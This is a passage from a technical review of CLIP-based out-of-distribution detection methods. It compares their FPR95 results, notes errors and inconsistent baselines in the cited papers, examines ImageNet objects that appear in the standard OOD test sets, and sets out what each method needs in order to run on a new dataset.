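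ANTS takes no gradient steps and generates its negative texts from test images that are probably OOD, using a language model that can also process images. The texts are descriptions, such as "Icebergs floating in the water", and names for things that resemble an ID class, such as "Quesadilla" for images close to "burrito".

| Method | What changes during use | Gradient steps | Assumption about the test images |
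|---|---|---|---|
| AdaNeg | Stored image vectors | No | The word list identifies some OOD images reliably |
| TTL | Negative prompts and stored text vectors | Yes | The scores form an ID group and an OOD group |
| InterNeg | Added negative text vectors | Yes | Images that score below a fixed threshold are mostly OOD |
| ANTS | Generated sentences and labels | No | The images it collects are mostly OOD |

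TTL and InterNeg are therefore not training-free, even though neither trains before deployment. With all four methods, an image's score can depend on earlier images. All four also assume that later OOD images will resemble earlier ones.

Standard tests satisfy that assumption unusually well because each combines ImageNet pictures with pictures from a single OOD collection. TTL averages an FPR95 of 12.46% on the usual four sets. In 2024, NegLabel's score had a higher FPR95, 14.69%, even when its negative words were the true names of the OOD classes. Text vectors fitted to images may describe those images better than class names do, but they could also capture the general look of a collection.

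The results on Places favour the second explanation. Like SUN, Places contains many pictures of ImageNet classes. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check that found them in 59.5% of a sample. TTL accepted only 15.86% of Places. If the sample is representative, TTL must have rejected at least 73% of the Places pictures that fit an ImageNet class, while accepting 95% of the pictures from ImageNet. The same calculation for NegLabel's 2024 result gives a rejection rate of at least 40%.

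Adaptation also helps much less when the OOD classes are close to ImageNet's. On such images, Xu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 69.45% for NegLabel, 67.51% for AdaNeg and 65.43% for InterNeg.

### What a new dataset requires

When the classes change, NegLabel, CSP and NegRefine need the new class names and a rebuilt word list, but no labelled images. The list must be rebuilt because a word that was a useful negative may describe one of the new classes. For example, if the user adds "tiger" to "cat", "dog" and "truck", the word "jungle" may count against tiger pictures that the detector should now accept.

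NegLabel builds a list of negative words in a few minutes on one graphics card. When the classes change, NegRefine must also repeat its questions about subcategories, but it could reuse its answers about proper nouns, which don't depend on the classes. Ansari and colleagues kept their ImageNet list for two other datasets with the same class names and selected new lists for two that contain only some of ImageNet's classes.

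The 2026 methods differ in what they need when the classes change. InterNeg needs labelled images of the new classes. The debiased method selects its dictionary words without using the class names, so it can keep them and recompute only the correction. TTL needs no word list, but its negative prompts contain the class names, so it must relearn them from the new test images.

The settings are harder to transfer. In the tests for LAPT, the wording before each label could change FPR95 by more than 10 points. Finding a good wording required a test set with known OOD images, which someone with a new dataset may not have.

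## How large the gains over training-free scoring are

The size of the gain depends mostly on which training-free score is the baseline. On the ImageNet-1K test, MCM had an FPR95 of 42.74% in 2022, and NegLabel, which also needs no training, had 25.40% in 2024. A trained method with an FPR95 of 30% would therefore be a large improvement on MCM but worse than NegLabel.

The table compares the main methods on this test, all using a ViT-B/16 image encoder. It includes one method not yet described, from *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, in which Kim and Hwang (2025) retrained both of CLIP's encoders on all the ImageNet training images. CLIPN and NegPrompt start from the OpenCLIP project's open weights, while most of the others appear to use OpenAI's. The results down to CSP date from 2022 to 2024, and those below it from 2025 and 2026.

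| Method | ID images per class | CLIP weights | FPR95 | Points below MCM | Points below NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | OpenAI | 42.74% | 0 | −17.3 |
| CLIPN | 0 | OpenCLIP | 31.10% | 11.6 | −5.7 |
| LSN | 64 | OpenAI | 30.22% | 12.5 | −4.8 |
| NegPrompt, original paper | 16 | OpenCLIP | 23.01% | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| NegPrompt, rerun | 16 | unclear | 37.34% | 5.4 | −11.9 |
| NegLabel | 0 | OpenAI | 25.40% | 17.3 | 0 |
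| CSP | 0 | OpenAI | 17.51% | 25.2 | 7.9 |
| FA | 16 | OpenAI | 25.68% | 17.1 | −0.3 |
| Negative feature tuning (Zhu and colleagues) | 4 | OpenAI | 22.79% | 20.0 | 2.6 |
| Cross-modal alignment | about 1,280 | OpenAI | 19.93% | 22.8 | 5.5 |
| IIM | 16 | OpenAI | 21.37% | 21.4 | 4.0 |
| ANTS | 0 | OpenAI | 11.20% | 31.5 | 14.2 |

All of these methods improve on MCM, by between 5 and 32 points. NegLabel is a much harder baseline. CLIPN, LSN and FA don't match it, and NegPrompt matches it only in its original experiment. The best few-shot methods beat NegLabel by 3 to 4 points, and retraining both encoders beats it by only 5.5 points. No method in the table that trains on ImageNet images matches CSP, which needs only a word list.

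ANTS has the lowest error rate, but it writes its negative texts after looking at test images.

### Two sets of CLIP weights

Wang and colleagues built CLIPN on an OpenCLIP model but copied MCM's results from the MCM paper, which almost certainly used OpenAI's weights. When Kim and Hwang reran MCM on the standard CLIP-B/16, they got 43.63%, within one percentage point of the figure in that paper.

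The change of weights could matter a lot. Wang and colleagues ran one simple score, which they call MaxLogit, on their own OpenCLIP model. It is the largest similarity to any class name. Ming and colleagues had measured the same score a year earlier.

| OOD set | FPR95, Ming and colleagues (2022) | FPR95, Wang and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 61.66% | 60.88% |
| SUN | 64.39% | 44.83% |
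| Places | 63.67% | 55.54% |
| Textures | 86.61% | 48.72% |
| Average | 69.08% | 52.49% |

The same score is 16.6 points better in the 2023 paper, a larger difference than CLIPN's 11.64-point gain over MCM. Different prompt wording may explain part of the 16.6-point difference. Wang and colleagues give no MCM result for their OpenCLIP model, so some of CLIPN's gain may come from that model's weights rather than from the "no" encoder.

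They also report a gain of 23.25 points with the smaller ViT-B/32. It looks twice as large as the ViT-B/16 gain only because the ViT-B/32 comparison omits MCM, leaving MaxLogit as the best remaining score. CLIPN's gain over MaxLogit with ViT-B/16 was nearly the same, at 21.39 points.

### Errors and baselines in the NegPrompt paper

Li and colleagues (2024) state that NegPrompt lowers FPR95 by about 28 points compared with CoOp. They used the wrong average for CoOp, 51.68% instead of 38.94%, so the real difference is about 16 points. They also miscopied MCM's result on SUN as 34.59% instead of 37.59%, though their average for MCM is correct.

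The paper also has a test that it calls hard OOD detection, which divides ImageNet's own classes into ID and OOD in four ways. These are the FPR95 results from 2024:

| Method | All dogs (ID), non-animals (OOD) | Half of the hunting dogs (ID), other four-legged animals (OOD) | Two mixes of common classes | First 100 classes (ID), other 900 (OOD) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 9.17% | 56.40% | 33.05% | 4.73% | 25.83% |
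| MaxLogit | 0.49% | 8.69% | 34.34% | 2.66% | 11.55% |
| CLIPN | 2.07% | 10.55% | 36.85% | 4.68% | 13.53% |
| CoOp | 6.78% | 50.76% | 33.89% | 5.11% | 24.14% |
| NegPrompt | 0.62% | 7.60% | 22.89% | 1.60% | 8.18% |

MCM is a poor baseline here. A photo of a dog matches the names of several similar breeds almost equally well, so the gaps between match scores that MCM relies on are small. The photo still matches those names better than a picture of a chair does, and MaxLogit uses that difference. Without any training, MaxLogit does better than CLIPN on all four splits.

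NegPrompt is 17.7 points better than MCM but only 3.4 points better than MaxLogit. Most of the 3.4 points come from the mixed classes, where it lowers FPR95 from 34.34% to 22.89%. Despite the test's name, most of these error rates are lower than on the usual test. Li and colleagues attribute this to the splits having far fewer ID classes.

The same table gives LoCoOp an FPR95 of 41.44% and an AUROC of 98.83% on the last split, which can't both be right. At the FPR95 threshold, 5% of ID images score too low to pass, and 41.44% of OOD images score high enough. The OOD image thus outscores the ID image in at least $0.05 \times 0.4144 = 2.07\%$ of all ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC can't exceed 97.93%. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error. If the FPR95 were 4.14%, LoCoOp's average would be about 24.8%, close to CoOp's, instead of the printed 34.15%.

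### ImageNet objects in the OOD sets

Many pictures in the usual test's OOD sets show ImageNet classes, even though Huang and Li chose the categories to avoid overlap. This is a more serious problem, and it affects every result on the test.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random pictures from each of 12 OOD sets. They found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from iNaturalist. Ansari and colleagues did the same for SUN and found 26.2%, while Bai and colleagues had counted 36%, so the count depends somewhat on who judges the pictures.

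Some of the overlap comes from categories that are ImageNet classes under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places, which matches "hay" in ImageNet. Other images happen to contain an ImageNet object, such as a plane in the sky or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

The third column gives the figures that a perfect detector would get if it accepted 95% of the pictures showing an ImageNet class and rejected all the others.

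| OOD set | Pictures with an ImageNet class | FPR95 of a perfect detector | MCM (2022) | Cross-modal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 30.91% | 1.65% |
| SUN | 26.2% | 24.9% | 37.59% | 16.84% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 44.69% | 27.65% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 57.77% | 33.58% |
| Average | 28.5% | 27.0% | 42.74% | 19.93% |

Even MCM has a lower FPR95 on Places than a perfect detector would. Eight of the twelve average FPR95s in the first table, including NegLabel's, are also lower than the perfect detector's average. Below about 27%, a lower FPR95 may mean that a method is better at rejecting pictures it should accept.

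The estimate is strict because Bitterwolf and colleagues count an ImageNet object even if it is in the background or partly hidden. A detector that classifies pictures based on the main subject could reasonably reject some of these. Still, a difference of 3 or 4 points between two methods near 20% is weak evidence that one recognises unfamiliar objects better.

The overlap can also hide differences between methods. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two older scores on an ordinary image classifier, before and after removing images that contained ImageNet objects from their sample of Places. FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for the largest softmax value and by 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis score, which measures distances between image features.

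One of their examples shows how a weaker model can benefit. The picture is of a flying fox, a bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong classifier recognised the oranges and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. A weaker one classified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the picture, which counted as correct.

### Results on cleaner pictures

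Bitterwolf and colleagues also made a new OOD set, NINCO, with 5,879 pictures from 64 classes, and checked each picture for ImageNet objects. Ansari and colleagues tested NegRefine on NINCO, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O (4.9% of whose pictures show ImageNet classes) and "Clean", the 2,715 pictures that passed the manual check of the 12 older sets. The table gives FPR95 with ViT-B/16.

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
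|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.20% | 41.03% | 57.79% | 79.33% | 52.59% |
| CLIPN | 19.11% | 30.36% | 41.56% | 66.51% | 39.39% |
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 35.11% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 34.47% |
| NegRefine | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 30.12% |

On these pictures, CLIPN still beats MCM by 13.2 points, NegLabel by 17.5 and NegRefine by 22.5. CLIPN's gain is slightly larger than on the usual test, but the difference in weights probably remains, since Ansari and colleagues used the released CLIPN models.

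NegLabel's lead over CLIPN comes entirely from iNaturalist. Without that set, CLIPN averages 46.1% and NegLabel 46.2%. The iNaturalist pictures all show plants, and WordNet contains many plant names, so a list of negative words probably suits them unusually well. On NINCO, CLIPN is 2.2 points better than NegLabel, which is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 1.8 points that Ansari and colleagues found among CLIPN's three released models.

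The default settings of the word-based methods may also suit the usual test sets better than the cleaner ones. NegLabel and CSP keep the 15% of words least similar to the class names. On the cleaner sets, CSP did best when it kept 60%, with an FPR95 of 32.98%. Even with all the words, it reached 33.49%, better than its default. The longer list raised FPR95 on iNaturalist from 1.54% to 5.85% but lowered it on NINCO from 68.65% to 65.28%. Words close to the class names seem useful when the unknown objects are also close to those names.

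A larger CLIP model also helps, and it helps more on these sets than on the usual four. With ViT-L/14 and 336 by 336 pixel images, NegLabel's average fell from 35.11% to 31.63% and NegRefine's from 30.12% to 23.27%. On the usual four sets, *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* reports 23.80% for NegLabel with the same model, only 1.6 points below its 2024 result with ViT-B/16. NegRefine with the much older ResNet-50 encoder had 34.48%, slightly better than NegLabel's 35.11% with ViT-B/16.

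### Unknown classes that resemble the known ones

Ansari and colleagues left out methods that train on ID images, so their results don't cover LSN or NegPrompt. Noda and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods, including NegPrompt and NegLabel. NegLabel had the highest AUROC on distant OOD classes (94.83%) and on wildlife photos (78.74%). On ImageNet-X, where the ID and OOD classes are closely related, its AUROC was only 72.15%, below MCM's and almost 9 points below NegPrompt's.

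NegLabel's selection rule may explain its weakness on ImageNet-X. If the ID classes include the dalmatian and the OOD classes include the Great Pyrenees, the most useful negative label would be the name of another dog breed, which the rule tends to discard. EOE, a training-free method in which a language model suggests names for possible unknown classes, reached 77.07%, almost the same as CLIPN. NegPrompt therefore beat the best training-free score by 3.9 points.

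CLIPN's best result in that study is harder to trust. Its AUROC on the "hard" test was 82.51%, compared with 70.44% for NegLabel. This test combines NINCO with SSB-hard, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard pictures they sampled. Even a perfect detector can't tell those pictures from ID images, so its AUROC on SSB-hard would be about $0.584 + 0.416 \times 0.5 = 79.2\%$. NINCO is unlikely to have raised CLIPN's result above that, because Ansari and colleagues measured only 78.72% for CLIPN on NINCO.

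With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, CLIPN again does better on similar classes and NegLabel on very different ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* reports an FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 50.67% for CLIPN and 72.09% for NegLabel, and on house numbers of 71.72% for CLIPN and 22.78% for NegLabel. NegLabel has the better average FPR95, 47.96% against 52.80%, but CLIPN has a slightly better average AUROC.

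When Noda and colleagues also added drawings, corrupted images and newly collected photos of the same classes to ImageNet-X, AUROC fell by 3.7 points for NegLabel, 5.5 for MCM, 5.8 for NegPrompt, 7.2 for CoOp and 7.3 for CLIPN. They conclude that few-shot training biases a method towards the style of its training images. This can't be the whole explanation, because CLIPN lost the most and was not trained on any ImageNet images.

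### What ordinary fine-tuning adds to each score

Most papers change the training and the score at the same time, so their results don't show how much each contributes. Kim and Hwang tested several kinds of ordinary fine-tuning on the same CLIP-B/16 and scored each with both MCM and NegLabel. One method, FLYP, continues CLIP's contrastive training on ImageNet images, with the class names as captions. CoOp and LoCoOp used 16 images per class, while FLYP and cross-modal alignment used all the training images. "Close sets" refers to SSB-hard and NINCO.

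| Training | FPR95 on usual sets, MCM | FPR95 on usual sets, NegLabel | FPR95 on close sets, MCM | FPR95 on close sets, NegLabel | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.63% | 27.97% | 83.78% | 75.85% | 66.60% |
| CoOp | 36.59% | 26.28% | 81.67% | 62.96% | 71.95% |
| LoCoOp | 34.49% | 37.83% | 82.21% | 71.27% | 71.72% |
| FLYP | 38.44% | 26.39% | 67.89% | 63.66% | 82.58% |
| Cross-modal alignment | 39.18% | 19.93% | 71.96% | 56.25% | 82.64% |

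With MCM as the score, every kind of training helps on the usual sets, by 4 to 9 points. But changing the score of the untrained model to NegLabel helps by 15.7 points. (NegLabel has 27.97% here instead of 25.40% because Kim and Hwang did not divide the words into groups.)

With NegLabel as the score, CoOp and FLYP improve detection by less than 2 points on the usual datasets, and LoCoOp makes it almost 10 points worse. Only cross-modal alignment produces a large gain, of 8 points. Kim and Hwang attribute the difference to the "modality gap", the separation of CLIP's image and text vectors into two clusters, which leaves an in-distribution image not much closer to its class name than to unrelated words.

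Their change to the training loss is small. Let $s_{kj}$ be the similarity between image $k$ and text $j$ in a batch. The loss for an image becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\frac{s_{kk}}{\tau} + (1-\lambda)\log\sum_{j} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}$$

and the loss for a text changes in the same way. With $\lambda = 0$, this is CLIP's ordinary loss, and adding the same amount $c$ to every similarity leaves it unchanged. With a positive $\lambda$, the same addition lowers the loss by $\lambda c/\tau$. Training therefore moves ID pictures closer to all the ID class names, even if the gaps between the names stay the same.

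MCM can't benefit from this because its score depends only on those gaps, but NegLabel can, as long as the negative words don't move closer too. The results on the usual sets fit this explanation, since cross-modal alignment does slightly worse than FLYP when both are scored with MCM and 6.5 points better when both are scored with NegLabel.

Training helps much more when the unknown classes are close to the known ones. In that setting, CoOp lowers FPR95 by 12.9 points compared with NegLabel, and cross-modal alignment lowers it by 19.6. The figures for NINCO alone are more reliable, because SSB-hard contains so many ImageNet objects. On NINCO, FPR95 is 69.82% for NegLabel, 57.71% with CoOp and 49.70% with cross-modal alignment. NegRefine reaches 61.96% without any training, about two thirds of the way from NegLabel to CoOp.

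None of the methods in this comparison learns negative prompts. The comparison shows that training can improve on negative words alone, but not that the training has to teach the model what an image is not.

Ming and Li compared fine-tuning methods in 2023, using the MCM score and 16 training images per class. On ImageNet-1K, CoOp reached an FPR95 of 37.74%, about as good as the 38.17% of the larger CLIP-L/14 without training. Training was unnecessary when the ID classes were car models, where FPR95 was 0.11% for untrained CLIP and 0.05% for CoOp. On the more varied Caltech-101, CoOp lowered FPR95 from 15.28% to 6.41%.

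TipAdaptor stores the vectors of the same training images and compares new images with them. It reached 6.19% on Caltech-101 without any gradient steps.

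## What must be trained again for a new dataset

When the known classes change, a detector must be retrained only if it learns something separate for each class. LSN learns separate negative prompts for each class, so it has none for "rabbit" until it has trained on pictures of rabbits. NegPrompt can add the word "rabbit" after its shared vectors without retraining, and CLIPN also needs only the name. But a detector that can run on new class names may do worse on them than CLIP without further training, so retuning can help even where it isn't required.

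### The least that each method needs

The last two columns of the table give the minimum a user must do before the method can run on new data, apart from setting a threshold.

| Method | Trained parts | Training data | If the class names change | If only the image style changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | None | Encode the new names | Nothing |
| NegLabel | None | None | Encode the new names and select new negative words | Nothing |
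| CLIPN | "No" text encoder and "no" prompts | About 3 million captioned web images | Encode the new names with both text encoders | Nothing |
| LSN | One shared positive prompt, three negative prompts per class | 64 labelled images per class for ImageNet-1K, 128 for smaller datasets | Label images of the new classes and train their negative prompts | Nothing |
| NegPrompt | One positive and two negative prompts, all shared | 16 labelled images per class | Insert the new names | Nothing |
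| ID-like | One positive prompt per class, 100 negative prompts without class names | 1 or 4 labelled images per class | Label images of the new classes and train their positive prompts | Nothing |

A change of style, such as from photographs to drawings, leaves every class name valid, so all six methods still run. Their error rates may rise, however.

For LSN, training negative prompts only for the new classes is probably not enough. Suppose a user adds "rabbit" to a list of 100 classes and trains three negative prompts for it. The old negative prompts for "cat" should now match rabbits, but they have never been trained on any. LSN's loss also compares the negative texts of all classes in one softmax, so it is safer to retrain the negative prompts for every class.

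ID-like's negative prompts contain no class names and carry over unchanged, but they were trained on the backgrounds of the old pictures. If those backgrounds included sand and sea, and the new list includes "beach", the prompts will count against pictures that the detector should accept. It is also unclear whether ID-like needs new positive prompts. Bai and colleagues describe one learned prompt per class, but Zhu and colleagues list only about 16,000 learnable parameters for the method, too few for a thousand separate prompts. Zhu and colleagues may have tested a version whose prompts share vectors.

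### Thresholds

The scores of ID images change with the list of classes, so the user has to set the threshold again even if nothing needs training. The user usually chooses a threshold that accepts a high share of ID data, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

MCM shows how badly an old threshold can fail. Its score is the largest of $K$ numbers that add up to 1, so it can't be below $1/K$. CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so at a temperature of 1 the score can't be much higher than

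$$\frac{e^{0.3}}{e^{0.3} + (K-1)e^{0.1}} \approx \frac{1.22}{K}$$

Ming and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.011 in their 2022 analysis of a task with 100 classes. The table shows what that threshold would do with shorter and longer class lists.

| Number of classes | Lowest score | Highest likely score | Effect of a threshold of 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.119 | Accepts every image |
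| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0122 | Accepts some images and rejects others |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00122 | Rejects every image |

Scores based on plain similarity don't shrink as the list grows, but they depend on how broad the class names are. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) took a threshold chosen on ImageNet-1K and tested it on other datasets, where the task was to decide whether an image belongs to a single named class. No single threshold was best in every test. On iNaturalist, images matched broad names less closely than narrow ones, so a threshold that suits "daisy" may reject many plants when the class is "plant".

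To set a new threshold, the user needs some ID images but not their class labels. Someone only has to confirm that each picture belongs to one of the listed classes. With $n$ images, the share of later ID images that pass will typically differ from the intended 95% by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}}$$

or 2.2 percentage points for 100 images and 0.7 for 1,000. The user should not reuse the images that trained the prompts, because the prompts probably fit those images better than new ones.

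If the user also has class labels, they can estimate how OOD images will score. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) did this by using misclassified held-out ID images in place of OOD images. In its tests, which predate CLIP, the resulting threshold was always higher than the best one, so it rejected more images than necessary.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticises benchmarks that set a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, since a deployed detector has only one threshold. FPR95 as defined here avoids this problem because its threshold depends only on the ID images. But benchmarks compute that threshold from thousands of ID test images, and someone with a new dataset may have only a few.

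Some methods are less affected. CLIPN's two rules have built-in cutoffs and need no images, although one of them accepts the tiger in the earlier example. In 2023, Bai and colleagues plotted the scores of ImageNet and iNaturalist images and found a much wider gap between them with ID-like than with MCM. A slightly wrong threshold does less harm when the gap is wide, but iNaturalist is the OOD set on which ID-like does best.

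### NegPrompt trained on a tenth of the classes

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether NegPrompt's shared vectors work with class names not seen in training. They trained on 16 images for each of the first 100 ImageNet classes, inserted the other 900 class names into the learned prompts, and tested with all 1,000 classes as ID. The table gives average FPR95 on the usual four OOD sets.

| Method | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on 100 classes | Rise |
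|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 38.94% | 45.28% | 6.3 points |
| LoCoOp | 28.66% | 37.09% | 8.4 points |
| NegPrompt | 23.01% | 25.86% | 2.9 points |

NegPrompt's performance fell the least when the number of labelled images dropped from 16,000 to 1,600. CoOp trained on 100 classes did worse than untrained MCM.

LoCoOp's performance may have dropped less than it appears. Li and colleagues copied the 28.66% from the LoCoOp paper, where it was computed with the GL-MCM score, but ran the 100-class version themselves. If they scored their own run with MCM, the right baseline would be LoCoOp's 2023 MCM result, 33.98%, and the rise would be about 3 points.

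The experiment changes the class names but not the dataset. The 900 new classes come from the same collection of photographs as the first 100, and the OOD sets are the same. It is still a real test of new names, because the first 100 classes in ImageNet's usual order are all animals, from fish to geese, and the prompts had to carry over to classes such as furniture and vehicles. But it doesn't test a move from ImageNet to satellite images, which changes the kind of picture as well as the names.

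NegPrompt's performance fell more on the ImageNet splits that Li and colleagues called hard in 2024. Training on a tenth of the ID classes raised its average FPR95 on these splits from 8.18% to 13.36%, which is worse than the 11.55% of MaxLogit, which needs no training. On the split where half of the hunting dog classes are ID, FPR95 rose from 7.60% to 19.89%. On the split with 100 ID classes, where NegPrompt trained on only ten, it rose from 1.60% to 5.24%, slightly above MCM's 4.73%. The number of training classes may matter more than their share of the ID classes.

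These results probably also contain a copying error. NegPrompt's FPR95 on the split that mixes common classes is 22.89% with full training and 26.92% with a tenth of the classes. Both figures are identical to its results on SUN in the usual test, so at least one pair may be wrong.

NegPrompt's baseline performance is a larger uncertainty, because the 2024 rerun with all 1,000 classes did 14 points worse than the original. That gap is five times the loss Li and colleagues measured when they left out 900 classes.

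### Trained on ImageNet, used elsewhere

Zhu and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025, applying detectors tuned on ImageNet to other ID datasets without further training.

The experiments on new classes used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four fine-grained datasets. The OOD images for the two CIFAR datasets showed handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and textures. In the fine-grained datasets, half the classes were ID and half were OOD.

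The tests on new styles kept the ImageNet classes but used sketches, art and other renditions, photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and newly collected photographs. The table gives average FPR95. SCT is the variant of LoCoOp with weighted losses, and LAPT learns prompts for class names and for NegLabel's words.

| Method | ImageNet | New classes | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (no training) | 43.93% | 45.84% | 70.84% |
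| NegLabel (no training) | 25.40% | 35.82% | 30.26% |
| LoCoOp | 36.95% | 51.21% | 75.65% |
| ID-like | 30.07% | 63.09% | 63.46% |
| NegPrompt | 37.34% | 53.66% | 65.30% |
| SCT | 26.47% | 48.85% | 50.43% |
| LAPT | 23.40% | 40.43% | 44.90% |
| KR-NFT | 22.79% | 34.99% | 28.13% |

Both of LoCoOp's transfer averages and NegPrompt's average for new classes are 1 point lower here than the printed ones, which are higher than the individual results give. Most figures in the ImageNet column are repeated from other papers, so they may not come from the same trained models as the other two columns.

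Most methods did worse on new classes after tuning on ImageNet than with no tuning. LoCoOp, ID-like, NegPrompt and SCT don't use NegLabel's words, so MCM is the natural baseline for them. All four did 3 to 17 points worse than MCM. LAPT starts from NegLabel and did 4.6 points worse than it.

The results on new styles are more mixed. SCT, ID-like and NegPrompt still beat MCM by 20, 7 and 6 points respectively, but LoCoOp no longer did. LAPT was nearly 15 points worse than NegLabel. A user who switches from photographs to drawings may therefore still get better results from old prompts than from MCM, but would do better with NegLabel.

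On new classes, NegPrompt did about as well as MCM on the fine-grained datasets but worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a difference that the average doesn't show. On the fine-grained datasets, NegPrompt's FPR95 was 68.32% and MCM's was 68.72%. On CIFAR-10, NegPrompt's was 29.21%, about twice MCM's 14.28%, and on CIFAR-100 it was 63.44%, compared with MCM's 54.54%. New names alone can't explain this difference, because the fine-grained names are also outside the training list, and CIFAR-10's names, such as "dog", are mostly broader words for things that ImageNet shows.

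The images are a more likely cause, because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide. That would explain why NegPrompt lost so little performance in the 10% experiment, where the images stayed the same. But the OOD images also differ between these tests, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Small differences between the trained methods mean little, because Zhu and colleagues report different results elsewhere in the same paper for the move from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. There, LoCoOp has an FPR95 of 17.35% instead of 26.36%, and ID-like has 54.99% instead of 39.98%. Different numbers of training images could explain these discrepancies.

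### KR-NFT: small changes to the text vectors

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting and to prompts overwriting what CLIP learned in pre-training. Their method, Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning (KR-NFT), encodes NegLabel's class names and 10,000 negative words with CLIP's frozen text encoder, then adjusts the resulting vectors rather than the prompts.

For a text vector $c$, the adjusted vector is

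$$c' = \frac{\alpha \odot c + \beta}{\lVert \alpha \odot c + \beta \rVert}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. The scaling factors $\alpha$ start at 1 and the shifts $\beta$ at 0, so training begins with NegLabel unchanged. All class names share one pair of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and all negative words share another. A new class name therefore gets its adjustment automatically, as it would with NegPrompt's shared vectors.

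A small network also adjusts the factors for each image, using the image vector to compute amounts to add to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. CoCoOp is based on the same idea, but KR-NFT applies it after the text encoder, so it doesn't have to encode the texts again for every image. In the 2025 measurements, this made KR-NFT about as fast as fixed negative prompts, at 21.6 milliseconds per image.

The training images are crops chosen as in ID-like, from four pictures per class. One loss trains crops of the object to match their class name, and another trains crops of the background to match the negative words instead of the class names. A third loss penalises every text vector for moving away from its original position:

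$$\mathcal{L}_{KR} = \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M}\left(1 - \cos(c_i, c'_i)\right)$$

for $N$ class names and $M$ negative words. This penalty has a weight of 100 in the total loss, compared with 1 for the first loss and 0.3 for the second.

The penalty is strict enough that even a small shift must bring a large benefit to be worthwhile. As a two-dimensional example, let $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\alpha = (1.1, 0.9)$ and $\beta = 0$. The adjusted vector is about $(0.676, 0.737)$, and its cosine with the original is 0.995, which is a shift of less than 6 degrees. If every text vector moved this far, the penalty would be about 0.48. The first loss increases by the same amount when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.90 to about 0.55.

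Zhu and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured FPR95 on ImageNet, where they trained, and on CIFAR-10, where they didn't.

| Version | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel, no training | 25.40% | 12.15% |
| One scaling and shift for all texts | 25.02% | 26.08% |
| With factors that depend on the image | 25.21% | 20.43% |
| With the penalty | 25.09% | 11.86% |
| With separate factors for names and negative words | 22.79% | 11.41% |

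Scaling and shifting alone more than doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10 and barely helped on ImageNet. Adding the image-dependent factors reversed part of the increase on CIFAR-10, and adding the penalty reversed the rest.

The penalty also limits what KR-NFT can learn. On ImageNet, the complete method scored 22.79% with the penalty and 19.08% without it, where lower is better. A user who plans to tune on each dataset anyway could leave the penalty out and improve the result by 3.7 points.

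Zhu and colleagues report that KR-NFT lowers FPR95 by 5.44 points on new classes and 16.77 points on new styles compared with LAPT, the best of the other trained methods. Compared with NegLabel, which needs no training, the reductions are only 0.83 and 2.13 points. KR-NFT avoids the harm that tuning does elsewhere, but little of its benefit on ImageNet carries over to new classes.

Combining KR-NFT with LAPT has a similar effect. It lowered LAPT's FPR95 from 40.43% to 36.35% on new classes and from 44.90% to 41.08% on new styles, but both results are still worse than NegLabel's.

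Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also keep a tuned model close to CLIP, but they constrain its outputs instead of its text vectors. Their method, GOOD, adds a penalty to LoCoOp for each image:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-u)\,\mathcal{L}_{LoCoOp} + \lambda\,u\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}$$

Here $u$ is untrained CLIP's highest class probability for the image, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is the average difference between the outputs of the tuned and untrained models. The tuned model has to agree with CLIP on images that CLIP classifies confidently and can learn more freely from the others.

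With one training image per class and the GL-MCM score, GOOD lowered average FPR95 on the ImageNet-1K test from LoCoOp's 34.57% to 31.22%. With 16 images per class, it lowered FPR95 only from 29.39% to 28.83%. Staying close to CLIP evidently helps most when there are few training images. These tests use ImageNet as the ID dataset, so they don't show whether GOOD would carry over to new classes.

### Reusing a detector or tuning a new one

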